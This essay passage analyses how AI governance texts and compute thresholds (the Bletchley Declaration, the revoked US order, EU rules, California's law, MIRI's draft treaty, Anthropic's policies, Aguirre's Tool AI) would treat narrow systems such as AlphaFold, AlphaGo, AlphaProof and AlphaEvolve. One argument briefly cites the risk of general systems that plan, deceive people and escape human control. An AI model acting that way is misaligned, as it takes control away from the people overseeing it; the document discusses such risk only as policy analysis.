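*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the clearest official text that includes some narrow systems in the AI frontier. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it, as did the European Union. It describes the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

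The declaration adds that these systems must match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. It is unclear how this applies to a protein predictor, which in 2023 was far better than any chatbot at its own task but could not do other tasks. The most sensible reading is probably that the narrow system must be at least as capable of causing harm as those models. AlphaGo would then be outside the frontier despite its skill at Go, while a biological model could be inside, since the declaration names biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of particular concern. The declaration imposes no duties on developers, so nobody has had to settle which systems it covers.

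The United States went further in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an order President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until officials wrote more detailed conditions, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

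The concern was about biological design tools, AI systems that predict, simulate or help design molecules such as proteins. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names AlphaFold as an example. A tool that helps researchers design a medicine could also help someone design a toxin or pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but the tool could help someone alter a sequence so that the check might miss it.

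A threshold of 10^26 would have missed these tools, because they learn from much narrower data than a chatbot does and need far less computation. The lower threshold did cover some of them. EvolutionaryScale said in 2024 that training its protein language model ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP.

The order was inconsistent, though. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report, and defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of weights and uses across a wide range of contexts. Few biological models fit that definition, but the thresholds applied to "any model" that exceeded them. The drafters evidently wanted to include biological models. Still, a developer could have argued that the definition excluded its model.

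President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal measures on biology later that year dealt mainly with DNA suppliers. An executive order in May called for a revised system for screening DNA purchases, and the administration's AI Action Plan in July proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. The plan also called for the government to test frontier AI for biological risks, but neither it nor the May order restored a reporting threshold for biological models. In November, another executive order set up the Genesis Mission to speed up the use of AI in science, which encourages the kind of work that produced AlphaFold.

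California's law includes expert-level help with making biological weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk, but only when the help comes from a frontier model. The law wouldn't cover a biological design tool that gave the same help.

### How much computation AlphaProof took

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest general thresholds. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. No government has adopted the treaty.

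Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is easier to measure in advance. The European Commission suggests this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the maximum number of operations one chip can do per second, and U is the average share of that maximum the chips achieve.

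Hubert and colleagues put AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning run at about 80,000 days on one TPU v6e chip, or 6.9 billion chip-seconds. Google Cloud gives the chip's peak as 918 trillion operations per second. With U at 50%, the figure that the Commission uses in its own examples,

C = 80,000 × 86,400 × 9.18 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The true figure may be lower, because chips that guide a search sometimes sit idle while Lean checks a step. But the total would fall below 10^24 only if the chips averaged less than 16% of their peak. AlphaProof's earlier training on code and mathematics added at most about 2 × 10^23, which hardly changes the result.

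The same method gives a much smaller number for AlphaFold 2. Jumper and colleagues trained it for about 11 days on 64 of Google's older TPU v3 chips, each with a peak of 123 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP. This leaves out the computation used to predict the structures that they added to the training data.

For AlphaGo Zero, it is easier to count the games. In its 40-day run, it played 29 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. One evaluation by its network takes about 3.4 × 10^10 operations. If a game lasts about 200 moves and each simulation needs one evaluation, the total is

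29,000,000 × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

| Threshold | FLOP | AlphaFold 2 (4 × 10^21) | AlphaGo Zero (3 × 10^23) | AlphaProof (3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty: approval and monitoring | 10^22 | Below | Above | Above |
| EU: sign of a general-purpose model | 10^23 | Below | Above, but no language output | Above, but narrow |
| Revoked US order: biological models | 10^23 | Below | Not biological | Not biological |
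| MIRI's draft treaty: ban | 10^24 | Below | Below | Above |
| EU: general-purpose model presumed to pose systemic risk | 10^25 | Below | Below | Below |
| California, and the revoked US order for other models | 10^26 | Below | Below | Below |

AlphaFold 2 is below every computation threshold, including the one for biological models, although CSET names AlphaFold as an example of the tools that caused concern. Training it took nearly a thousand times less computation than training AlphaProof. MIRI's proposed treaty would not have required monitoring of its hardware either, because the 64 chips used were about as powerful as eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the treaty requires monitoring only for clusters more powerful than 16. Limits on computation are therefore a poor way to catch a lead in a narrow field, at least where good data and a clever design can make up for a small training run.

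### Whether search counts as training

Most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into choosing moves in the games it learned from, rather than updating the network. During the 40-day run, the network learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Learning from a position takes roughly three times as many operations as evaluating it, so all the learning took about 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.2% of the total. AlphaProof probably also used far more compute for searching than for learning, because it learned only from searches that succeeded.

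The European Commission has two methods for counting training computation. The one used to decide whether a model is general-purpose includes only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". If that excludes self-play, AlphaGo Zero's total drops from above the 10^23 threshold to far below it, and AlphaProof's might drop below it too.

To decide whether a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk, developers count nearly all the compute that improved its abilities. This includes compute used to generate private training data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By that rule, AlphaProof's failed searches would presumably count, as would the 100,000 TPU-days used to translate problems into Lean. If those TPUs were also v6e chips running at 50% of peak speed, AlphaProof's total would rise to about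 7 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold of 10^25.

Even this broader count leaves out most spillover. The Commission exempts computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", giving the example of exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. If Google learned from AlphaProof how to train Gemini better, none of AlphaProof's computation would count toward Gemini's total. But if Google trained Gemini on AlphaProof's unpublished proofs, the computation used to generate them would count. The computation used to train AlphaProof probably would not, because the Commission also exempts the training of a model whose outputs are used to train a newer one.

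Scher and colleagues avoid this split by defining a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, explicitly including reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play". This definition would presumably cover all of AlphaProof's main run and its test-time training. At the largest compute budget, test-time training took an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is twice the monitoring threshold, so an attempt at one Olympiad problem could require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

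AlphaEvolve would avoid the training limits because it never changes Gemini's weights. California's law counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards its threshold, but it doesn't specify whether generating the training examples counts.

### What MIRI's treaty would permit

The draft treaty is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence without stopping useful narrow AI. Application-specific research that does not advance general cognitive abilities, which would easily include AlphaFold, is "permitted and encouraged". The examples include drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

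Under the treaty's rules on training, a company planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would normally have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could create exceptions, for example for self-driving cars, under which runs up to 10^24 FLOP would be presumed acceptable and larger ones could go ahead under supervision. The United States and China could each veto such an exception.

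AlphaProof would need an exception like this, because its main training run was about three times the limit. Without one, the treaty would presume that Google was trying to build superintelligence, as it does for any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits, even if the resulting system can only prove theorems.

The research behind AlphaProof is harder to classify. The treaty restricts training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation it needs. A finished prover is not general-purpose, and "scientific discovery" is one of the permitted applications. But other developers could try AlphaProof's training method on a general model. In their notes on the treaty, Scher and colleagues write that the ban has to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train.

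The technical body would probably allow a small prover built with approved methods, but it would have good reason to restrict research on new ways of training one. The treaty separates "controlled" research, which governments monitor, from "banned" research, and AlphaProof could plausibly fall into either category. The treaty also allows American and Chinese auditors inside projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, which would suit a team like AlphaProof's.

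The treaty restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, so it would restrict using AlphaChip on Google's AI chips, even though AlphaChip can only arrange components. This is the clearest example of a rule that covers a narrow system because of what the system does for general models. The treaty would also restrict AlphaEvolve's work on those chips.

### What Anthropic promised

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic was explaining its approach to publishing research, not promising never to build or release the best model. It also said that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

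The document has no separate category for narrow systems, but its definition of capabilities research can apply to them. The definition covers work that makes AI generally better at any sort of task, such as game playing, and includes improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms. Publishing AlphaZero's algorithm would have gone against the document's policy, but training a chess network and keeping the method private probably would not.

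When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and reported that it beat GPT-4 on many benchmarks, several people said they had understood from the company's leaders that its releases would not push the frontier forward. Others disputed that Anthropic had ever promised this. The evidence is mostly recollections of private conversations, and Anthropic has not published such a promise. The dispute was about general models like Claude, so even the strongest version of the alleged promise gives little guidance on whether releasing a protein predictor or a theorem prover would count as pushing the frontier forward.

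Anthropic sets out its current commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it rewrote in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer includes an unconditional promise to pause training even if other companies continue.

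The 2026 policy doesn't set separate rules for narrow systems either. Its thresholds concern dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or automating research. By that standard, a superhuman Go player would not matter. A system that could only design pathogens would raise the policy's central concerns, and so would one that took over much of the work of AI research.

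## Should a narrow lead count against an organisation that has promised restraint?

Anthropic's published policies leave open whether an organisation that has promised not to push the AI frontier may still build the world's best protein predictor. The argument for allowing it has three steps:

1. The reason for restraint is the danger that comes from general ability, such as people losing control of a system that can plan, deceive them and improve itself.
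2. A narrow system has no general ability.
3. A narrow lead therefore adds nothing to that danger and does not break the promise.

A narrow system lacks general ability almost by definition. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, gives a better reason to treat it differently, which is that its developers know the limits of what it can do before they release it. In *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that a top chess program may make moves nobody could predict, but it will not do anything except play chess. The developers of GPT-4 did not know its limits before release, because it picked up many abilities that they had neither intended nor expected.

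However, a narrow system can still be dangerous. Aguirre himself would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it was narrow and took no actions of its own. Many promises of restraint can fairly be read as covering only general AI and leaving the misuse of biology tools to other rules. But existing laws barely cover narrow biology tools, so an organisation that made such a promise would need to make a second one about harm.

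The conclusion also leaves out everything a project produces besides the finished system. AlphaEvolve made Gemini slightly cheaper to train, and AlphaGo's methods may have carried over to general models. The finished system can also add to what general AI can do. The forum post *llms as a planning overhang* argues that better planning tools are harmless at first but make later AI agents more powerful. Similarly, any agent can now look up a structure in AlphaFold's database. The post suggests slowing down tools and speeding up agents, so that agents arrive when there are fewer tools for them to use, but this advice is of little use now that capable agents exist.

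The argument for exemption therefore holds for the narrow system, at least if the promise covered only general ability, but not for the whole project.

### Narrow AI as an alternative to general AI

Aguirre wants governments to block AGI and superintelligence and encourage what he calls Tool AI. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would regulate them according to how many of the three they have:

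| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| One property | No requirements | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two properties | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm |

A separate cap would prohibit any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, pending an international agreement. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show they were at fault. The developer of a system with a "fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" could avoid strict liability.

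AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, so it would face the lightest of these requirements. Aguirre calls AlphaGo "capable but narrow and very controllable". But he rates MuZero as strong in both generality and intelligence, which would mean registration and audits. He must be rating the algorithm, because each trained MuZero network is narrow.

Two of his footnotes weaken the case for a simple exemption. In one, he warns that pushing any of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others. In the other, he predicts that developers working under a computing limit might spend half of it on a general model and the other half on making that model superhuman at a few things. The model would still be a general system, even though its lead was narrow.

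Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, makes a similar proposal in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants to build systems that exceed human ability in particular domains but have limited autonomy. He argues that these pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a superintelligence without such limits. His main example is MAI-DxO, a medical system that diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for the best doctors.

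Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports for a Ukrainian news site that a later study found a smaller but still large gap of 83% to 36%. The doctors were generalists working alone with reference materials, while hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams.

MAI-DxO coordinates several agents that run on general models and act as a panel of doctors, so it is not narrow in the way AlphaFold is. According to Сизов, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Improving this "domain-specific" system therefore depends partly on somebody advancing the general frontier.

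Another of Suleyman's examples is a companion that helps everyone learn, be productive and feel supported, which is about as general as an AI product can be. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Microsoft's superintelligence team was building its own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries. This is consistent with what Suleyman wrote, because he said only that the systems would "tend towards the domain specific". But his proposal limits how people use a system much more than it limits the system's general ability, so it is a weak test of restraint.

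### Do tools stay tools?

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that developers will keep AI systems as tools that only give advice, partly because of competition. If a human reviewer takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, better software can at most double the program's speed. Beyond that, the firm can only go faster by removing the reviewer. Similarly, in chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, the human players used to add a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions, but from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

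Branwen also argues that systems learn better when they can act, because they can choose which data to collect and how long to think about a problem. His example is AlphaGo, which became superhuman only when self-play took it beyond the positions in its collection of human games. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related point about language models. It argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies want this because customers do.

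These are good arguments about autonomy, but they apply much less to generality. Self-play made AlphaGo's training more like an agent's, yet AlphaGo could still only play Go, and a trading program with no human reviewer still only trades. Gwern's argument therefore counts more against Aguirre's lighter treatment of passive systems than against his lighter treatment of narrow ones. AlphaFold 2 is also a counterexample to the claim about learning, because it chose no actions and still beat every rival.

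The argument does matter for spillover. If the best narrow systems usually learn by acting, their builders will develop better ways to train agents, and those methods may also work on general models.

More recent advocates of specialisation disagree that general models will prevail over specialised ones. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a family of specialist models, each superhuman in its own domain, that cooperate as human experts do, and argues that specialised designs and carefully chosen data can achieve this without extreme scale. But a large enough family of specialists would together be general, so a rule that exempted each model separately would let an organisation assemble a general system entirely from exempt models.

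Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure how quickly AI acquires new skills, which raises a different problem. By that standard, a laboratory that could produce a new AlphaFold every month would be advancing the frontier quickly, even if it released only narrow systems. None of these authors offers specialisation mainly as a form of restraint, and their arguments don't show that it would work as one.

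### Four possible rules

If an organisation counted every narrow lead as a breach of its promise, it could not build the world's best Go player, protein predictor or weather model. Outsiders could easily check compliance in fields with a blind public contest such as CASP, but not if the organisation kept its best system secret. The organisation could also evade the rule by stopping just short of first place, or by defining the domain so that somebody else led it. The rule would also not cover important research that never produces a leading system, such as OpenAI's work on PPO, the forerunner of R1's training method.

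If no narrow lead counted against the organisation, outsiders would only have to check that a system was narrow, which they could do by giving it unrelated tasks. But even if a Go program failed every unrelated task, the organisation could later use the same training method on a language model. The organisation could also put a general model inside a medical or mathematical product and call the product narrow.

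A third option is to count only leads in work that speeds up AI research. This would forbid using AlphaChip to lay out AI chips or AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training, but would allow AlphaGo and AlphaFold. The same optimiser can improve both delivery routes and training code, so the organisation could build it for a permitted purpose and quietly change its use. Outsiders would rarely notice, and they know that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% only because Google published the figure. The rule would also need to set a minimum speed-up, because ordinary programming tools speed up AI research a little too.

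The most flexible option is to assess a project by its expected spillover into general models. A judge would ask whether the organisation will publish methods that work on general models, whether a general model will share the narrow system's weights, and whether anyone will use the system or its output to train a general model. The project would count against the organisation if the total expected spillover were high enough. The same narrow system could be acceptable if the organisation prevented all three.

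Outsiders can easily check a company's publications, but checking its weights and training data requires an auditor with access to its records. Even an auditor would struggle to detect ideas that researchers carry from one team to another. Keeping a method secret makes it harder for competitors to use, but the company can still use it in its own general models.

Aguirre's method for counting computation would help an auditor trace training data, because it includes the computation used to train any model that supplied data to a later one. It stops only where a person has significantly changed the input. If Google trained Gemini on AlphaProof's proofs, AlphaProof's training would count towards Gemini's total, whereas the European Commission would probably leave it out. But AlphaProof's main run would add only about 3% to a training run of 10^26 FLOP. That addition would indicate that Gemini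 had used AlphaProof's work, but wouldn't measure how much the work had helped. The total would also leave out any method that reached Gemini through researchers' own insights.

Expected spillover is also hard to estimate. Suppose a judge in 2016 had thought there was a 10% chance that AlphaGo's methods would bring reasoning models forward by a year. The expected spillover would be

0.10 × 365 = 36.5 days

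compared with about a day and a half for AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, using Epoch AI's central estimate of software progress. On these numbers, a rule about AI research alone would forbid the small, certain gain and allow the larger, uncertain one. But the 10% is invented. A judge who put the chance at 1% would get less than four days, and nobody could have shown which judge was right.

### Applying the rules to the four systems

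| What counts | AlphaGo in 2016 | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaProof | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every narrow lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested |
| No narrow lead | No | No | No | Contested |
| Leads in work that speeds AI research | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Leads with high expected spillover | Probably | Probably not | Yes | Yes, but the known gain is small |

AlphaEvolve is contested in the first two rows because it is a general model in a harness, so an exemption for narrow systems shouldn't automatically cover it. But it left Gemini's weights unchanged, so building it would break a promise about general models only if that promise covered new ways of getting more out of an existing model.

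AlphaProof proves theorems, which is not AI research in itself. If it belonged in the third row because its developers were studying how to train AI, almost any ambitious narrow project would belong there too, and the rule would lose its purpose.

AlphaGo probably counts if judged by expected spillover, because DeepMind published a way of combining learning and search that other laboratories could try on other problems. No general model shared its weights or learned from its games, so the judgement depends entirely on its methods. The evidence that those methods made general models arrive sooner is weak, but anyone judging AlphaGo in 2016 would have had to decide without that evidence.

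DeepMind also published AlphaFold 2's design, but its most distinctive parts deal with three-dimensional molecules and have no obvious use in a language model. Publishing a design therefore shouldn't by itself make a project count against an organisation. AlphaProof is the clearest example of a project that should count. It learned by a kind of training that also works on language models, DeepMind was building Gemini at the time, and Hassabis says AlphaProof helped lay the foundation for the company's general models.

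### What could anyone have known in 2016?

DeepSeek couldn't get tree search to work for R1 and relied instead on the simpler, older idea of rewarding right answers. Yet tree search is the part of AlphaGo that a panel of experts in 2016 would probably have worried about most.

The same panel might have missed the transformer. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 as a better design for machine translation, which looked like a narrow task, but it became the basis of most large language models. An exemption for narrow leads would have covered one of the most important steps towards general AI.

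In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the writer Robin Sloan observes that language models, like AlphaGo and AlphaFold, were each built for one purpose, and that the generality that came from training them at scale was a surprise. The developers of language models couldn't have applied a rule about generality correctly at the start, because they didn't yet know their systems would be general.

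Gwern's essay suggests how many possibilities there were. It cites several hundred papers, mostly from the 2010s, on networks that choose where to look, how long to compute, which examples to learn from or how to design other networks. Attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, is one of many entries. The essay also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who suspected in January 2019 that automated search would entirely replace the training and design tricks of the previous few years in less than ten years. Almost eight years later, developers still rely on the transformer, which people designed.

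A workable rule should therefore hold an organisation responsible for decisions it controls, without relying on guesses about which technique will matter. Before starting a narrow project, the organisation could state in writing what it will publish, whether it will share weights with a general model, and whether it will use the results to train one. An auditor could later compare the statement with what the organisation did.

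Of these decisions, publication deserves the most caution because it is irreversible. Google can stop training Gemini on AlphaProof's proofs, but DeepMind could not have withdrawn AlphaGo's methods once other laboratories had read about them.

### What would a strict rule cost?

AlphaFold provides the best evidence of what the world would lose if organisations gave up every narrow lead. Sun, Choi and Yin studied 245,396 experimentally measured protein structures in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026). Before AlphaFold 2's release in 2021, the share of novel proteins among projects' structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend.

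Other patterns also suggest that AlphaFold caused the change, which the timing alone wouldn't prove. The change was concentrated among proteins for which AlphaFold made confident predictions, and among papers that cited it. Those papers studied 38.3% more novel protein sequences than other papers from the same period. Papers that did not cite AlphaFold showed no clear change in trend.

Sun and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which a researcher weighs each project's expected value (its chance of success times its value if it succeeds) against its cost. In an invented example, two projects cost the same. Studying a familiar protein is worth 100 and has an 80% chance of success, while studying an unfamiliar one is worth 500 and has a 10% chance. The expected values are 80 and 50, so the researcher picks the familiar protein. If AlphaFold raises the chances to 88% and 30%, the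 expected values become 88 and 150, and the researcher switches. A tool that helped mainly with familiar proteins would instead push researchers towards those.

The change also reached other areas of biology. Among papers that used structural knowledge, the share studying genes with no measured protein structure was 5.58 percentage points above its earlier trend by 2025. Research on understudied human genes rose by 29% relative to 2020. Structures from papers citing AlphaFold appeared to be of lower quality, but the difference disappeared once the team allowed for the quality of the original data, so researchers seem to have used AlphaFold on harder proteins.

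Some of this may be due to who uses AlphaFold, since scientists who already wanted to study unusual proteins had more reason to try it. The study also measures what researchers worked on, not whether their work led to new treatments. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab comes a little closer to measuring that. According to Hassabis and colleagues, it found that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as to cite typical structural biology research. They also report that the AlphaFold database has more than a million users in low- and middle-income countries.

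A strict rule would probably have delayed these benefits rather than prevented them, because other teams were working on the same problem, although they were well behind in 2020. If only a few organisations had promised restraint, one that hadn't might have built an equally good system soon afterwards, which would have reduced both the loss to science and the effect of the promise.

A strict rule would have sacrificed a lot of scientific value in AlphaFold's case to prevent very little spillover. AlphaGo's direct benefits went mostly to Go players, while laboratories everywhere could study its methods, so it makes little sense to treat the two alike just because both were the best in their domains.

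Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by giving up AGI, because narrow tools and limited general models could provide most of the benefits, though he admits that cures for diseases would take longer and considers that a real loss. Hassabis thinks specialised models are more limited, and argues that limitless clean energy and cures for diseases we don't yet understand will need general AI. On both views, a ban on narrow leads seems to give up a lot. Narrow systems are a large part of what would make restraint bearable if Aguirre is right, and if Hassabis is right, an organisation that holds back general AI is already giving up a great deal and has even more reason to keep the benefits that narrow systems can provide.

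Under a rule based on expected spillover, a cautious judge might have objected to publishing AlphaFold's methods. DeepMind could still have preserved much of the system's value by releasing the predicted structures, which are what most biologists need, and keeping the network's design private. This would mainly have harmed other developers of protein models, who could not have studied or improved on the design.
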